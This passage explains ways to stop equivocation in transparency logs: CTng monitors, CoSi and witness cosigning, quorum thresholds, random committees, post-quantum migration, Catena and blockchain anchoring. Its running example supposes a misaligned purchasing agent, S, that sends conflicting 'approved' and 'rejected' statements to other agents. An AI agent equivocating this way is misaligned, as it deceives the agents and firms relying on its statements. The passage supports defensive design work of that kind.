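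Two conflicting tree heads prove that the operator equivocated. If the operator sends nothing by a deadline, each monitor signs an accusation, and f + 1 accusations count as proof of misbehavior. For every log, a browser expects either a jointly signed tree head or a proof of misbehavior. A corrupt monitor can't forge either one. It can only refuse to answer, in which case the browser tries another monitor.

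The waiting time in step 2 prevents equivocation. Let Δ be the maximum delay between two connected monitors and d the largest number of links a message has to cross. Suppose one honest monitor first receives "approved" and forwards it. The message reaches every other honest monitor within dΔ, so any of them that received "rejected" first must have done so by then. Its forwarded copy of "rejected" reaches the first monitor within another dΔ. If every monitor waits 2dΔ, honest monitors that first received different versions will discover the conflict before they sign.

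This is the two-round idea behind Crusader agreement, with a signature at the end that outsiders can check. It needs at least 2f + 1 monitors, so that f + 1 remain if f fall silent. The network must be (f + 1)-connected so that the honest monitors can still reach each other when any f drop out. Clocks must also agree to within a known limit.

Kong and colleagues tested a prototype on virtual machines, with eight logs receiving a total of 400,000 certificates an hour and an update period of ten minutes. With 32 monitors and f = 3, the last honest monitor finished 32.77 seconds after the process began. With f = 8, this rose to 67.11 seconds because the monitors exchanged more data. Erasure coding reduced it to 34.51 seconds. It splits the certificates into 32 pieces, any 16 of which are enough to reconstruct them, so each log has to send only one piece to each monitor. Tripling the number of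 certificates, with f = 3, raised the time to 77.04 seconds.

A certificate takes much longer than this to become usable. It may wait ten minutes for the next tree, and a browser that collects updates once per period may take another ten minutes to get the signed tree head, so the worst case is slightly over 20 minutes. If the purchasing agents used such a service, B and C could wait this long for statement 7, but they could not receive jointly signed trees that contradict each other. They would still need the rule that the first entry wins, in case S put both versions in the same log.

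Kong and colleagues acknowledge that they used synthetic data and did not test monitors spread around the world. They also leave a complete formal proof of security for later work. A single network failure could defeat the design by breaking its assumption about delays. With five monitors and f = 2, three contributions make a signature. If a network failure separates two honest monitors for longer than the waiting time, one may sign "approved" and the other "rejected". If the two corrupt monitors then sign both versions, each has the three contributions it needs.

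A larger group could avoid this by requiring more signatures. Under the formula for echo broadcast, q contributions out of n are safe without any limit on delays if 2q − n > f. For 32 monitors and f = 8, q must be at least 21. The 24 honest monitors can supply that many, provided each signs only one tree head per log and period. Raising the threshold from 9 to 21 would prevent contradictory signatures even during a network failure, although the monitors might have to wait for the failure to end before signing anything. Five monitors don't have this option if two may be corrupt, for the same reason that echo broadcast can get stuck among five agents.

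## Witnesses who cosign the log

Gossip can't help C if an attacker cuts C off from its peers. Cosigning avoids this problem by having witnesses compare tree heads before C sees them. The log's operator sends each new tree head to a set of independent witnesses. A witness signs it only if it extends the last tree head that the witness signed for that log. The operator then attaches these cosignatures to the tree head. C already has the witnesses' public keys, so it can check the cosignatures without contacting anybody.

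### CoSi

In *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015) proposed witness cosigning for certification authorities, time servers, software updates and logs. They assumed that an attacker might control every party the client could reach. Their protocol, CoSi, aimed for thousands of witnesses, so that corrupting enough of them would be very hard.

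A client can't download and check thousands of signatures for every statement, so CoSi combines them into one. It uses a public value G for which anyone can compute Gˣ from x, but nobody can feasibly recover x from Gˣ. Witness i has a secret key xᵢ and a public key Xᵢ = G^xᵢ. To sign a tree head M:

1. The operator announces a new round.
2. Each witness picks a random secret vᵢ and sends back G^vᵢ. The product of these values is V.
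3. The operator computes c = H(V ‖ M) and sends c and M to the witnesses.
4. Each witness that approves M returns rᵢ = vᵢ − c·xᵢ. The sum of these values is r.

The signature is the pair (c, r), which has the same size however many witnesses took part. The client multiplies the witnesses' public keys to get X, computes Gʳ·Xᶜ, and checks that hashing the result with M gives c. This works because the secret keys cancel out, leaving G raised to the sum of the vᵢ, which is V. If some witnesses are offline, the operator lists them in the signature. The client leaves their keys out of X and decides for itself how many absences to tolerate.

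CoSi also arranges the witnesses in a tree, so that each one combines the answers from those below it and the operator talks to only a few. With 8,192 witnesses and a round trip of 100 milliseconds between any two machines, signing took less than two seconds on average and always less than three. Syta and colleagues ran the witnesses on 32 or fewer physical machines, which probably slowed the signing. Collecting separate signatures instead became impractical beyond 256 to 512 witnesses.

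The operator has to wait for the witnesses before it can publish anything, so CoSi suits statements that can be signed in batches. Witness membership can't be open to everyone, or an attacker could enroll thousands of fake witnesses. Anyone can join in gossip, so Syta and colleagues saw the two methods as complementary.

### A request to a witness

Today's public witnesses each produce a separate signature, which is simpler and works well when there are few witnesses. They follow an open specification, the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, under which a witness has to store only the latest tree head it has cosigned for each log.

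Suppose a witness has cosigned the purchasing agents' log at size 6. The operator adds S's "supplier X approved" as entry 7 and sends the witness three things: the old size, 6; a consistency proof from size 6 to size 7; and the new tree head with the operator's signature. The witness then does the following:

1. It checks that it knows this log and that the operator's signature is valid.
2. It checks that the old size matches the last tree head it cosigned. If not, it refuses and replies with the size it has on record, so that an honest operator can send the right proof.
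3. It checks the consistency proof. If the old and new sizes are equal, the roots must also be identical.
4. It saves the new tree head in place of the old one.
5. It returns its cosignature, which covers the size, the root and the current time.

A proof may contain at most 63 hashes, so this takes little work even for a log with billions of entries.

Suppose the operator has a second tree with "rejected" in seventh place. If the operator submits this tree to the same witness with an old size of 6, the witness replies that it is already at 7. If the operator gives the old size as 7, the roots differ and the witness refuses. Adding an eighth entry to the false tree doesn't help, because no consistency proof can connect it to the tree the witness has signed. An honest witness therefore only signs trees that extend the one it has already signed. It also holds the operator's signatures on two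 different trees, and the specification allows it to keep such requests as possible proof of misbehavior.

These checks would also have contained Venafi's accident. Any witness that had cosigned the last tree head before the crash would have refused to cosign the smaller one that followed, and readers who required cosignatures would have ignored that tree head.

Witnesses don't read the entries, as Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* points out. They would cosign a log that contains both "approved" and "rejected" as S's statement 7, so the agents still need a rule such as "the first entry wins".

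### A witness that forgets

The witness must compare the old size with its record and save the new tree head in a single step that no other request can interrupt. The specification describes what can go wrong otherwise. Suppose the witness is at size 5 and two requests arrive at almost the same time:

1. Request A, for size 6, passes the checks.
2. Request B, for size 7 with "approved" as the last entry, also passes.
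3. The witness saves size 7 and returns a cosignature for it.
4. The witness goes back to request A, saves size 6 over size 7, and returns a cosignature for size 6.

The witness has now signed a newer tree than the one in its record. If the operator submits the tree with "rejected" in seventh place and a valid proof from size 6, the witness will sign that too, so even an honest witness can sign two conflicting histories.

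Restoring a witness from an old backup has the same effect. If the backup dates from when the log had six entries, the witness has no record of signing "approved" and will sign any valid extension of those six entries. Losing the record completely is worse, because the witness then treats every log as new. For a new log, the old size is zero and the consistency proof is empty, so the operator could replace the entire history. *Split-Trust*, a guide to running one's own witnesses, warns that its default software keeps the record only in memory, so a restart erases it.

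A witness that may have lost part of its record should therefore start again with a new key, as should an agent restored from a backup. Readers have to count that witness among the dishonest ones until they remove the old key from their lists.

### How many cosignatures are enough

Let W be the number of witnesses, b the largest number that may be dishonest or forgetful, and q the number of cosignatures a reader requires. The overlap argument for echo broadcast applies here as well. The operator can't obtain q cosignatures on each of two conflicting trees if

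2q > W + b,

and the dishonest witnesses can't stop the log by staying silent if

q ≤ W − b.

Both conditions can hold only if W ≥ 3b + 1.

With ten witnesses, of whom three may be dishonest, 2q must exceed 13, so q must be at least 7. Only seven witnesses are sure to answer, so q must be exactly 7. Any two sets of seven share at least four witnesses, and at least one of those is honest and would refuse to sign both trees. If readers accepted six cosignatures, the operator could send "approved" to three honest witnesses and "rejected" to three others. The three dishonest witnesses would sign both trees, giving each one six cosignatures.

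A group can choose a different balance between fraud and outages:

| Cosignatures required from ten witnesses | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Silent witnesses needed to stop the log |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 8 |
| 6 | 2 | 5 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 |

**The one-third limit now applies to the witnesses instead of the agents.** B and C no longer rely on the other agents' reports of statement 7, so they can't accept different versions even if S, D and E are all misaligned. Five agents can then withstand two Byzantine members, as they can with an honest log operator. This requires that fewer than a third of the witnesses be dishonest, which is probably easier to arrange because the witnesses do one mechanical job, don't run language models and have no stake in which supplier wins. Unlike CTng, whose monitors wait a fixed time before signing, the rule needs no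 limit on message delay, because a slow network can hold up the seventh cosignature but can't produce a second valid tree.

If S and the operator work together, they can get seven cosignatures for "approved" or for "rejected", but not for both, so C never sees a valid "rejected" once B has a valid "approved". An operator that shows witnesses different trees may also make its own log permanently unusable. If all ten witnesses are honest and it sends each tree to five of them, neither tree gets seven cosignatures. No witness can switch to the other tree, so readers will never accept another tree head from that log.

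Syta and colleagues describe clients that require F + 1 cosignatures when F witnesses may be faulty. At least one honest witness must then have seen the statement, so a forgery is hard to keep secret. But two clients can still receive conflicting statements. Preventing this requires a higher threshold, which a footnote in the same paper gives as 2F + 1 cosignatures from 3F + 1 witnesses.

In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda sets up a service for looking up people's encryption keys, whose users require cosignatures from two of three witnesses. By the formula, this prevents split views only if all three witnesses are honest. Geomys, the organization that runs the keyserver, also owns one of the witnesses. It could show a different tree to each of the other two, which would sign honestly, and have its own witness sign both trees. A single witness colluding with the log is therefore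 enough to split users' views, though Valsorda writes that users are safe unless a quorum colludes. Withstanding one dishonest witness would take three cosignatures from four witnesses.

### What the formula takes for granted

The overlap argument depends on everybody choosing from the same witnesses. Niels, a participant in a 2022 discussion about Sigsum, a project that logs signatures, pointed out that if clients and monitors trust completely different witnesses, the operator can show each set of witnesses a different tree and nobody will notice. The five firms should therefore give all their agents the same list of witnesses and the same threshold. In the current protocol, the operator contacts the witnesses, so it can choose which tree to send to each one. Niels suggested making operators commit to a tree head before learning which witness is asking for it.

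Readers and monitors may use different thresholds. If readers require r cosignatures and monitors require m, their trees must agree when

r + m > W + b.

Valsorda gives the example of readers who require cosignatures from three of ten witnesses and monitors who require eight. Since 3 + 8 is one more than ten, the two groups are only certain to share one witness, which is enough if all ten are honest. If two may be dishonest, monitors need all ten cosignatures. B and C could also hold three cosignatures each on conflicting trees. The monitors would notice a problem when they couldn't collect enough cosignatures, but the agents might have acted by then.

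An operator can also hide new entries from monitors by giving them an old tree head that the witnesses really did cosign. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* leaves this problem open and notes that the mechanism for monitors is still under discussion. Valsorda recommends checking the dates on the cosignatures, which works well when the threshold is high. Suppose readers have accepted a tree of size 7 with seven out of ten cosignatures, and up to three witnesses are dishonest. At least four honest witnesses have signed size 7 and will never put a new date on size 6. At most six witnesses could still do so, which is too few for a monitor that also requires seven. A monitor that requires seven cosignatures from the past minute can therefore be only about a minute behind the readers, if the witnesses' clocks are right. However, the operator must then renew the cosignatures every minute, even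 when it has nothing to add. Valsorda's keyserver renews them once a day when it is idle, so its monitors have to accept cosignatures up to a day old.

The number b is also hard to estimate, because witnesses may fail together. Transparency.dev reports that custodians around the world hold 15 ArmoredWitness devices, small machines built for cosigning. But it counts them as one "reputational unit", because a single team at Google, TrustFabric, is behind them all. Counting them as 15 independent witnesses would greatly overestimate the protection they provide. The same team developed OmniWitness, the software that IPng Networks runs on its own witnesses. A bug in OmniWitness like the race described above could make witnesses at several organizations forgetful at once. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes a witness that runs in the same process as some of Geomys's test logs and on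 the same machine as its production logs. An intruder on that machine might control both a log and one of its witnesses.

An honest operator that runs several witnesses can still sign conflicting trees if those witnesses don't share their records. Valsorda mentions policies that let any one of an operator's witnesses sign on its behalf. Under such a policy, if a log sends "approved" to one witness and "rejected" to another, both may sign, and the operator has in effect signed both. Google's staging witness avoids this because its servers in several regions share a database.

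Software can also count the cosignatures wrongly. Docker's *CVE-2026-49834* describes a flaw in a program that checks whether signatures appear in enough separate logs. The program counted entries instead of logs, so one compromised log could meet the threshold alone by forging several entries. Version 1.1.5 fixed this, and Cosign, a widely used signing tool, was never at risk because it requires only one log. The same mistake would be easy to make with witnesses. The protocol allows a witness to return several cosignatures in one reply, and IPng Networks publishes two keys for each of its witnesses, one for an older signature method and one for a newer one. A program that counted signatures could count four of these witnesses as eight. Programs should count each operator once, however many keys and machines it has.

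### Committees drawn from the users

A few dozen witnesses may not be enough for a service with a billion users. In *Consistency-or-Die*, Brorsson, Pagnin and colleagues call the usual proposals of 10 to 50 witnesses highly inadequate for WhatsApp, iMessage or Zoom. A powerful attacker could corrupt a committee whose members are known, but a much larger committee would require users to spend more data and computing time, and trustworthy outside organizations are hard to find.

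Their alternative replaces the fixed committee with randomly chosen users. In each period, the service collects new entries, then sends every user a signed view of the log. Each user then combines a shared random seed with a secret key to compute a number. If the number is low enough, the user joins the committee for that period and signs the view they already received, attaching a proof that they were selected. Nobody else can tell who is on the committee until its members sign, so an attacker doesn't know whom to bribe or hack. Finally, all users download the committee's endorsements. Those who don't find enough for their own view stop using the service, which is what "die" in the title refers to.

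Florindo (2025), in *Realizing Consistency-or-Die*, built a prototype and considered about 1.07 billion users, each with a one-in-a-million chance of selection, which gives a committee of about 1,074. If 60% of users are honest and active, 20% are malicious and the rest are offline, about 644 honest and 215 malicious members will sign. A service that shows half the users a false view can get about 322 honest and 215 malicious endorsements for each version, or 537 in total. The quorum has to lie between 537 and 644, with some margin for chance. If a third of users are malicious and the rest are honest and active, both limits come to about 716 and no quorum works. Florindo likewise concludes that the protocol can handle at most one third malicious users. A larger committee makes it harder for an attacker to reach that share, but the limit is the same as for ten witnesses.

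Whether it does so for AI agents depends on who can register them. Agents are easy to copy, and a service that can enroll fake users could make them a third of the population without corrupting anyone. Similarly, whoever can influence the seed could try many values until one selects an unusually large number of their own accounts. Florindo compares three ways to generate the seed. The prototype simulated large committees by having a few users sign many times, and Florindo used a slower computer to approximate a phone.

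There are far too few purchasing agents for random selection. Random selection might suit a marketplace with millions of agents, if each one has to prove it belongs to a different firm or person.

### The public witness network in 2026

The Witness Network maintains public lists of logs that witnesses can load automatically, so the operator of a new log doesn't have to negotiate with each witness. Valsorda added the keyserver to the test list with a short request and then chose three witnesses. Cosigning added less than a second to each update. If the purchasing agents' log published a tree head every second, S would wait about two seconds before sending B a statement with its proof.

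Several of the witnesses are not ready for serious use. In spring 2026, Google had development and staging witnesses and was still preparing a production one. It warned that it might reset the development witness without notice, which would erase the witness's record of what it had signed. That witness is one of the three that Valsorda's keyserver relies on. In November 2026, IPng Networks was running a testing and a staging witness, which it promised to support until December 2029, but it had no launch date for its production witness. Geomys describes its own as a staging witness with decent odds of encountering bugs, and nobody gets paged if it goes down.

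Capacity may also limit use by AI agents. The designers intended the protocol for many logs that change rarely. IPng Networks' staging witness accepts 100 requests a second, although the company has tested it at 600 requests a second and with 50,000 logs. One of the lists it serves allows for 40,000 logs, each of which could update only once every 400 seconds if all were equally active. Thousands of small groups of agents should therefore share a log instead of each running one that updates every second.

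### If somebody can forge cosignatures

All the arithmetic about dishonest witnesses assumes that nobody can forge a witness's signature. An attacker who could compute secret keys from public ones could forge cosignatures from all ten witnesses and show C any tree. The real witnesses would have no record of this, and adding more witnesses wouldn't help.

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026 make this concern more urgent. The companies said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and that they would move their own systems to post-quantum standards by the first half of 2027. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of sensitive government systems to speed up the same move. Neither announcement named the affected algorithms, so specialists tried to work them out from the NSA's advice.

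Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. These include Ed25519, which many witnesses use. Valsorda's evidence is that the NSA told organizations to look for such curves but still allowed a larger curve and RSA, an older method, as temporary substitutes. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less convinced, because earlier NSA guidance had already specified the same larger curve and RSA. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince of Cloudflare, who said the company had received a briefing and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. Prince had more information than the other two but couldn't share the details. Given Hurst's objection, the NSA's list doesn't settle the matter, but all three recommend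 moving to post-quantum methods, and operators of new logs have little reason to wait.

The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* recommends that witnesses use ML-DSA-44, a post-quantum signature method, and *Transparency Log Cosignatures* recommends it for all new deployments. With this method, seven cosignatures grow from 448 bytes to about 17 kilobytes, which agents that exchange a few statements a minute can easily handle. CoSi's combined signature would be much smaller, but its prototype used a 256-bit elliptic curve, and the method's security depends on the kind of problem that Valsorda suspects is easier to solve than people thought.

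The firms have to add the new keys and also remove the old ones from every agent's list. If C accepts either an Ed25519 or an ML-DSA-44 cosignature from each witness, an attacker will forge the Ed25519 ones.

The operator also needs a new key, because witnesses accept a request from anyone who supplies a tree head with the operator's signature. Somebody who could forge that signature could add a few entries of their own and have the witnesses cosign the result. The witnesses would then refuse the real operator's next tree head, and the log could not continue.

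Old evidence also loses its value once people can forge the signatures on it. If B then shows an auditor two conflicting statements with S's Ed25519 signatures, S's owner can say that someone forged one of them. The log can preserve this evidence because its current root covers every earlier entry. If the witnesses sign that root with ML-DSA-44 before forgery becomes practical, they show that all the old signatures in the log existed by then, so nobody can plausibly dismiss them as later forgeries.

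## Blockchains as a shared broadcast medium

Witness cosigning works only if the five firms can find enough suitable witnesses and agree on a list of them. A blockchain is a public record that strangers already maintain, and its rules prevent one kind of equivocation, spending the same coin twice. If S has to spend a particular coin to make statement 7, the rule against spending it twice also stops S from making a second statement 7.

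### One coin per statement

Bitcoin, the first blockchain, is a list of payments grouped into blocks. Each block has an 80-byte header, which contains the hash of the previous header and the root of a Merkle tree of the block's payments. Participants called miners compete to add the next block by trying headers until they find one with a low enough hash. The difficulty adjusts so that a miner succeeds every ten minutes on average, and the winner collects new coins and the payers' fees. If the chain splits into two branches, everyone follows the one that took more computing work.

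A payment, or transaction, takes coins from an output of an earlier transaction and puts them in new outputs. Nobody can spend an output twice, because miners reject any block that contains a second transaction spending it.

Tomescu and Devadas (2017), in *Catena*, used this rule to build a log. If S kept one for its own statements, it would work as follows:

1. S creates a genesis transaction with an output that only S's key can spend. The other agents get a copy of this transaction with their software, and it identifies S's log in the way that a public key identifies a signer.
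2. To make statement 1, S spends that output. The new transaction has two outputs. One holds a hash of the statement and can never be spent. The other returns the remaining coins to S.
3. To make statement 2, S spends the coins that came back from statement 1, and so on. The transaction for statement 7, "supplier X approved", spends the output left by statement 6.

To put "rejected" under the same number, S would need a second transaction that spends the output left by statement 6. Miners will include only one of the two, and the other can then never join the same chain. This makes it safe for S to run a Catena log, whereas S could have kept two versions of a transparency log it ran itself.

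### What B and C check

B and C don't need to download every payment ever made. Each can run a light client, which downloads only the headers and follows the chain with the most work. S sends them its transaction and the Merkle path that links it to a header. Before accepting statement 7, the client checks that:

- the transaction has the right format, with one statement and one output for the next transaction to spend;
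- the Merkle path leads to the root in the header;
- the first input spends the output left by statement 6;
- S's signature is valid;
- enough blocks confirm the transaction, with six as the recommended minimum.

Here, an inclusion proof for "approved" also shows that "rejected" is absent, which it wouldn't in an ordinary log. Both transactions would have to spend the same output, and the miners have already checked that nothing else in the chain spends it. C therefore doesn't need to read any other transaction to learn that no rival statement exists. It relies on the miners for this because a light client can't check other people's payments itself.

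The proof fails if the client skips the third check. S could then put "approved" and "rejected" in two unrelated valid transactions and show one to B and the other to C. A dated entry in a blockchain proves that a statement existed at that time, but doesn't rule out a conflicting one. Tomescu and Devadas found this weakness in Keybase, a directory of encryption keys that wrote its root hash into Bitcoin every six hours. Keybase signed those transactions with a known key but didn't chain them together, so the machines that supplied a light client with data could have hidden some transactions from it.

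The five agents could also share a log by making each output spendable by any of them. If two agents try to add a statement at the same time, the miners decide which goes first. S could win every time by offering higher fees, so the agents need to agree on a maximum fee. S could also end the log for everyone by spending the output on something else, whereas with separate logs it could end only its own.

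### Fees then and now

In 2016, when a bitcoin cost about $707, Tomescu and Devadas calculated a fee of 12 US cents for each statement. Keybase was paying 7 cents for a transaction that could wait longer for confirmation. A statement and its proof took about 600 bytes. The light client needed 35 megabytes of headers instead of the full 90-gigabyte blockchain. A log could add one statement every ten minutes, and clients accepted each statement after about an hour.

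Bitcoin now prices transactions by the "virtual byte", a measure of size that discounts signature data. On November 28, 2026, a transaction needed to pay 3.4 satoshis (hundred-millionths of a bitcoin) per virtual byte to get into the next block, according to the price display on Basis Desk's *Bitcoin Block Size vs Block Weight* (2026). At that rate, Catena's 235-byte transaction would cost 799 satoshis, or 47 cents. A week later Whale Alert (2026), which tracks large transfers, listed bitcoin at $45,386, down from $59,374, so the same fee came to 36 cents. Adding a log statement to every block would cost between $50 and $70 a day.

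Users who can wait can pay much less. The Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒's *比特幣史上第二多交易區塊出爐 1.1萬筆交易手續費僅約180美元* (2026) describes a November block whose 11,255 transactions cost about $180 in total fees, or about 1.6 cents each.

Bitcoin reached block 977,760 on November 27, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Rises 7.61% as Weak Fees Pressure Miners* (2026). At 80 bytes each, the headers now total about 78 megabytes, just over twice the 2016 total but still a small download for a server.

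### The odds of undoing six blocks

Clients wait for six blocks because the most recent blocks can still be replaced. Suppose S works with miners who control a share q of all computing power, while honest miners control p = 1 − q. S publishes "approved", and its partners secretly build another branch that contains "rejected". B accepts "approved" once z blocks confirm it. If the secret branch ever overtakes the public one, everyone switches to it and C accepts "rejected".

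An attacker who is n blocks behind eventually catches up with probability (q/p)ⁿ, provided q is less than p. While honest miners find z blocks, the attackers find λ = zq/p on average. Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, treated the attackers' actual number of blocks, k, as following a Poisson distribution with that average. The attack then succeeds with probability

P = 1 − Σ (e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!) · (1 − (q/p)^(z−k)),

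where the sum runs from k = 0 to z − 1. Each term is the chance that the attackers have found exactly k blocks and never make up the remaining z − k.

With 10% of the computing power and z = 6, the attackers find an average of 0.67 blocks while B waits, and the formula gives P = 0.024%. With 30%, the average is 2.57 blocks and P is 13.2%.

These figures are slightly too low, as Grunspan and Pérez-Marco (2017), in *Double Spend Races*, showed. Nakamoto assumed that the honest miners take exactly the expected time, but they sometimes take longer, which gives the attackers more time as well. The exact probability is

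P = 1 − Σ (p^z qᵏ − q^z pᵏ) · C(k + z − 1, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For z = 6, this gives 0.059% for attackers with 10% of the power and 15.6% for those with 30%. To push the risk below 0.1%, B has to wait for 6 blocks in the first case and 32 in the second. Those 32 blocks would take over seven hours, because the attackers' machines no longer help to extend the public chain. Against attackers with 45%, B would need 539 blocks.

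B can also consider how long the blocks took. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco's formula for a known waiting time puts the success rate of attackers with 10% of the power at about 0.4% if six blocks take twice as long as expected. B is safer waiting for a few more blocks when the chain is slow.

A successful attack still leaves evidence. Catena clients remember the last 100 statements, so B would notice that "rejected" had replaced "approved". B would then hold two conflicting statements signed by S, which prove that S equivocated, though B may already have placed its order.

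### Chains that finalize by voting

Ethereum, another large blockchain, replaced mining with voting. Its validators deposit coins, known as their stake, and a larger stake gives a validator's vote more weight. A block becomes final once validators with at least two-thirds of the stake have voted for it. Any two groups that large share at least a third of the stake, so two contradictory blocks can both become final only if validators with at least a third of the stake vote for both. This is the overlap rule from echo broadcast, except that it counts coins instead of agents. Validators who sign contradictory votes leave proof of it, and the protocol takes part of their deposits.

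Finality on Ethereum takes 16 minutes on average, according to the Ethereum Foundation. Voting runs in periods of 32 slots, and each slot lasts 12 seconds. A block needs two full periods, which take 12.8 minutes, and waits half a period on average for the first to begin. The foundation wants to shorten this, but *Upgrading Finality 2* (Edgington, 2026) still describes a plan to be carried out in stages. It also describes a faster rule that can confirm a block in about 13 seconds when the network runs smoothly. This rule doesn't tolerate network delays, and no deposits back it. If the network has trouble, clients go back to waiting for finality.

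Solana, a chain built for speed, began using a new voting protocol called Alpenglow in October 2026 (Radar Digital, *Solana activates Alpenglow and replaces TowerBFT on mainnet*, 2026). It aims to finalize blocks in 150 milliseconds. *What Solana’s 150-Millisecond Finality Actually Guarantees* (Brooks, 2026) explains that whether a given block meets this target depends on the network and on how many validators are available. The fastest route needs votes from 80% of the stake. Finishing in one round also reduces the safety margin, and Alpenglow's design assumes that dishonest validators hold less than 20% of the stake instead of less than a third.

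Mining and voting respond differently when the network fails. Suppose a fault divides Bitcoin's miners into two equal halves, with B on one side and C on the other. Each half keeps adding blocks at half the usual rate. S sends "approved" to one side and "rejected" to the other, and after about two hours both statements have six confirmations. When the connection returns, the network discards one branch, but B and C have already acted. If the same fault divided Ethereum's validators, at most one side could have two-thirds of the stake, so one or both sides would stop finalizing, and contradictory blocks could not both become final. eth2book.info's *Part 2*, an introduction to Ethereum, states that no practical protocol can always be safe and always make progress.

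A chain with finality can also serve as the public board on which every agent posts before it reads. Each agent must wait until its own post is final, then read every earlier entry. At least one of B and C then sees the other's message, however slow the private links between agents are, as long as both can read the chain.

Ethereum also makes it easier to number each statement. It runs small programs called contracts, and a contract can store one value for "S, 7" and reject any other. At the prices Basis Desk displays, storing one hash would cost less than half a cent, assuming the transaction uses roughly 50,000 units of computation.

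### Anchoring batches instead of posting statements

*b_verify* (Aspegren, 2018) reports that a thousand applications using Catena would take up almost half of Bitcoin's capacity. Agents that exchange several statements a minute couldn't post each one to a Catena log, which can add only one statement per Bitcoin block. They could instead keep an ordinary transparency log and have its operator write the latest root hash into a blockchain at regular intervals, a technique called anchoring. One transaction then covers any number of statements. Anchoring hourly on Bitcoin would cost about $9 to $11 a day at the next-block rate.

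Anchoring only periodically leaves a gap before each anchor in which the operator can show different histories to different agents. Suppose the operator works with S and anchors the log hourly, on the hour. At 10:05 it shows B a tree whose seventh entry is "approved" and shows C one whose seventh entry is "rejected". At 11:00 it can anchor only one of these histories. If it anchors B's, C asks for a consistency proof between the tree head C holds and the anchored one, and the operator can't provide the proof. C learns soon after 11:00 that something is wrong, and by about noon six blocks have confirmed which version is in the chain.

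If the agents act on statements immediately, the anchor exposes fraud within a known time but doesn't prevent it. If they wait for the anchor and its confirmations, they never act on contradictory versions, but they can't use a statement made just after 10:00 until about noon. The group could act at once on decisions it can reverse and wait for the anchor before riskier ones, such as signing a large order.

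As with Keybase, the anchors must form a chain of spent outputs, or the operator could write two roots into the blockchain and show each agent a different one. The agents must also check that every anchored tree extends the one before. The blockchain ensures that everyone sees the same series of roots, but miners don't know what the roots stand for, so without this check the operator could anchor a tree with "approved" at 11:00 and an unrelated tree with "rejected" at noon.

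*b_verify* applies anchoring to many logs at once. An untrusted server keeps a Merkle tree with one leaf per participant, and S's leaf holds S's latest signed statement. The server anchors the root of this tree through a Catena log. To prove that S hasn't equivocated, the server supplies the Merkle path to S's leaf under every root since S's log began. If the proof left out a root, S could have made a contradictory statement under that root. Many hashes in these paths repeat from one root to the next, so the server doesn't have to send them again.

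In tests, Aspegren's server managed a million logs and processed 1,112 new statements a second. A single Bitcoin transaction covered 100,000 statements, so at a fee of 47 cents, each statement would cost about five millionths of a dollar. Participants needed to download only kilobytes a day. The server can stop working or refuse to include a statement, but it can't give B and C different histories of S's log unless it can double-spend on Bitcoin.

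A financial penalty could deter S from equivocating before the next anchor. Tomescu and Devadas describe an earlier proposal, non-equivocation contracts, in which S locks up some bitcoins and signs its statements by a special method. If S signs two different statements under the same number, the signatures together reveal the key to those bitcoins, and anyone who has seen both can take the money. S doesn't have to post its statements to the blockchain, so B and C can receive them immediately. But the penalty doesn't prevent equivocation. S may gain more from the fraud than it loses, and a thief who has stolen S's key would lose none of their own money.

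### Showing one agent a false chain

In an eclipse attack, the attacker controls all the connections through which C receives the blockchain, so it can hide the honest miners' blocks. It mines a private branch that contains "rejected" and shows C only that branch. The formula for six blocks doesn't apply, because the attacker no longer has to outpace the honest miners. With 10% of Bitcoin's computing power, the attacker needs ten hours on average to find six blocks, and it is certain to succeed if C keeps waiting.

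C can use a clock to detect this. An attacker with 10% of the mining power finds a block every 100 minutes on average. If Bitcoin's real miners mine at their usual rate, they leave a gap that long only about once every five months. A client that stops accepting statements after 100 minutes without a block would therefore rarely stop when there is no attack. The attacker can shorten the gap by mining in secret while C still sees the real chain and cutting C off only near the end. But the secret branch then has to almost keep up with the public one.

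The attack is also expensive. Each block on the real chain earns its miner 3.125 new bitcoins, but a block that only C sees earns nothing. Six private blocks therefore cost the attacker 18.75 bitcoins in lost income, or about $850,000 at the price on December 5. This is probably more than S could gain from misleading one buyer of parts. But the same six blocks could contain false statements for many victims, so even a small order could be at risk.

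C needs only one honest connection to defeat an eclipse. If two sources give it different chains, it can calculate which took more work, without counting votes or knowing which source to trust. The purchasing agents could send each other the latest headers along with their messages. C would then find the real chain as long as one honest colleague that has it can reach C. With tree heads, by contrast, C can see that two conflict but can't tell which is true.

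Each firm could also run a full node, a machine that downloads and checks every transaction. Tomescu and Devadas point out that a full node passes on any branch it receives. If an attacker shows it a secret branch longer than the public one, the rest of the network may adopt that branch, which spoils the attacker's plan to replace it later. A light client can't pass branches on. The full chain was growing by 52 gigabytes a year in 2016 and would now take up around 600 gigabytes at that rate, which is manageable for a firm but too much for a phone.

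Light clients also put a load on the network. In 2016 Bitcoin had about 5,500 full nodes, with room for at most 643,500 incoming connections. If each client kept eight connections open, the network could serve only about 80,000 clients, even if nobody else used it. Tomescu and Devadas therefore proposed a separate set of servers to pass on headers. Clients would have to query several, because one dishonest server could eclipse them.

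### Reorganizations, censorship and stolen keys

Bitcoin's chain occasionally loses a block or two when miners find competing blocks at the same time, and six confirmations are enough to protect against this. By 2017 it had also had three much larger reorganizations, each of which undid confirmed transactions. Software bugs caused the first two, in August 2010 and March 2013. During the second, a user double-spent coins at an exchange and quickly returned the money. The third came in July 2015, when several miners built on blocks they hadn't checked. One of those blocks was invalid, so the honest network ignored everything that followed it, and the miners lost more than $50,000.

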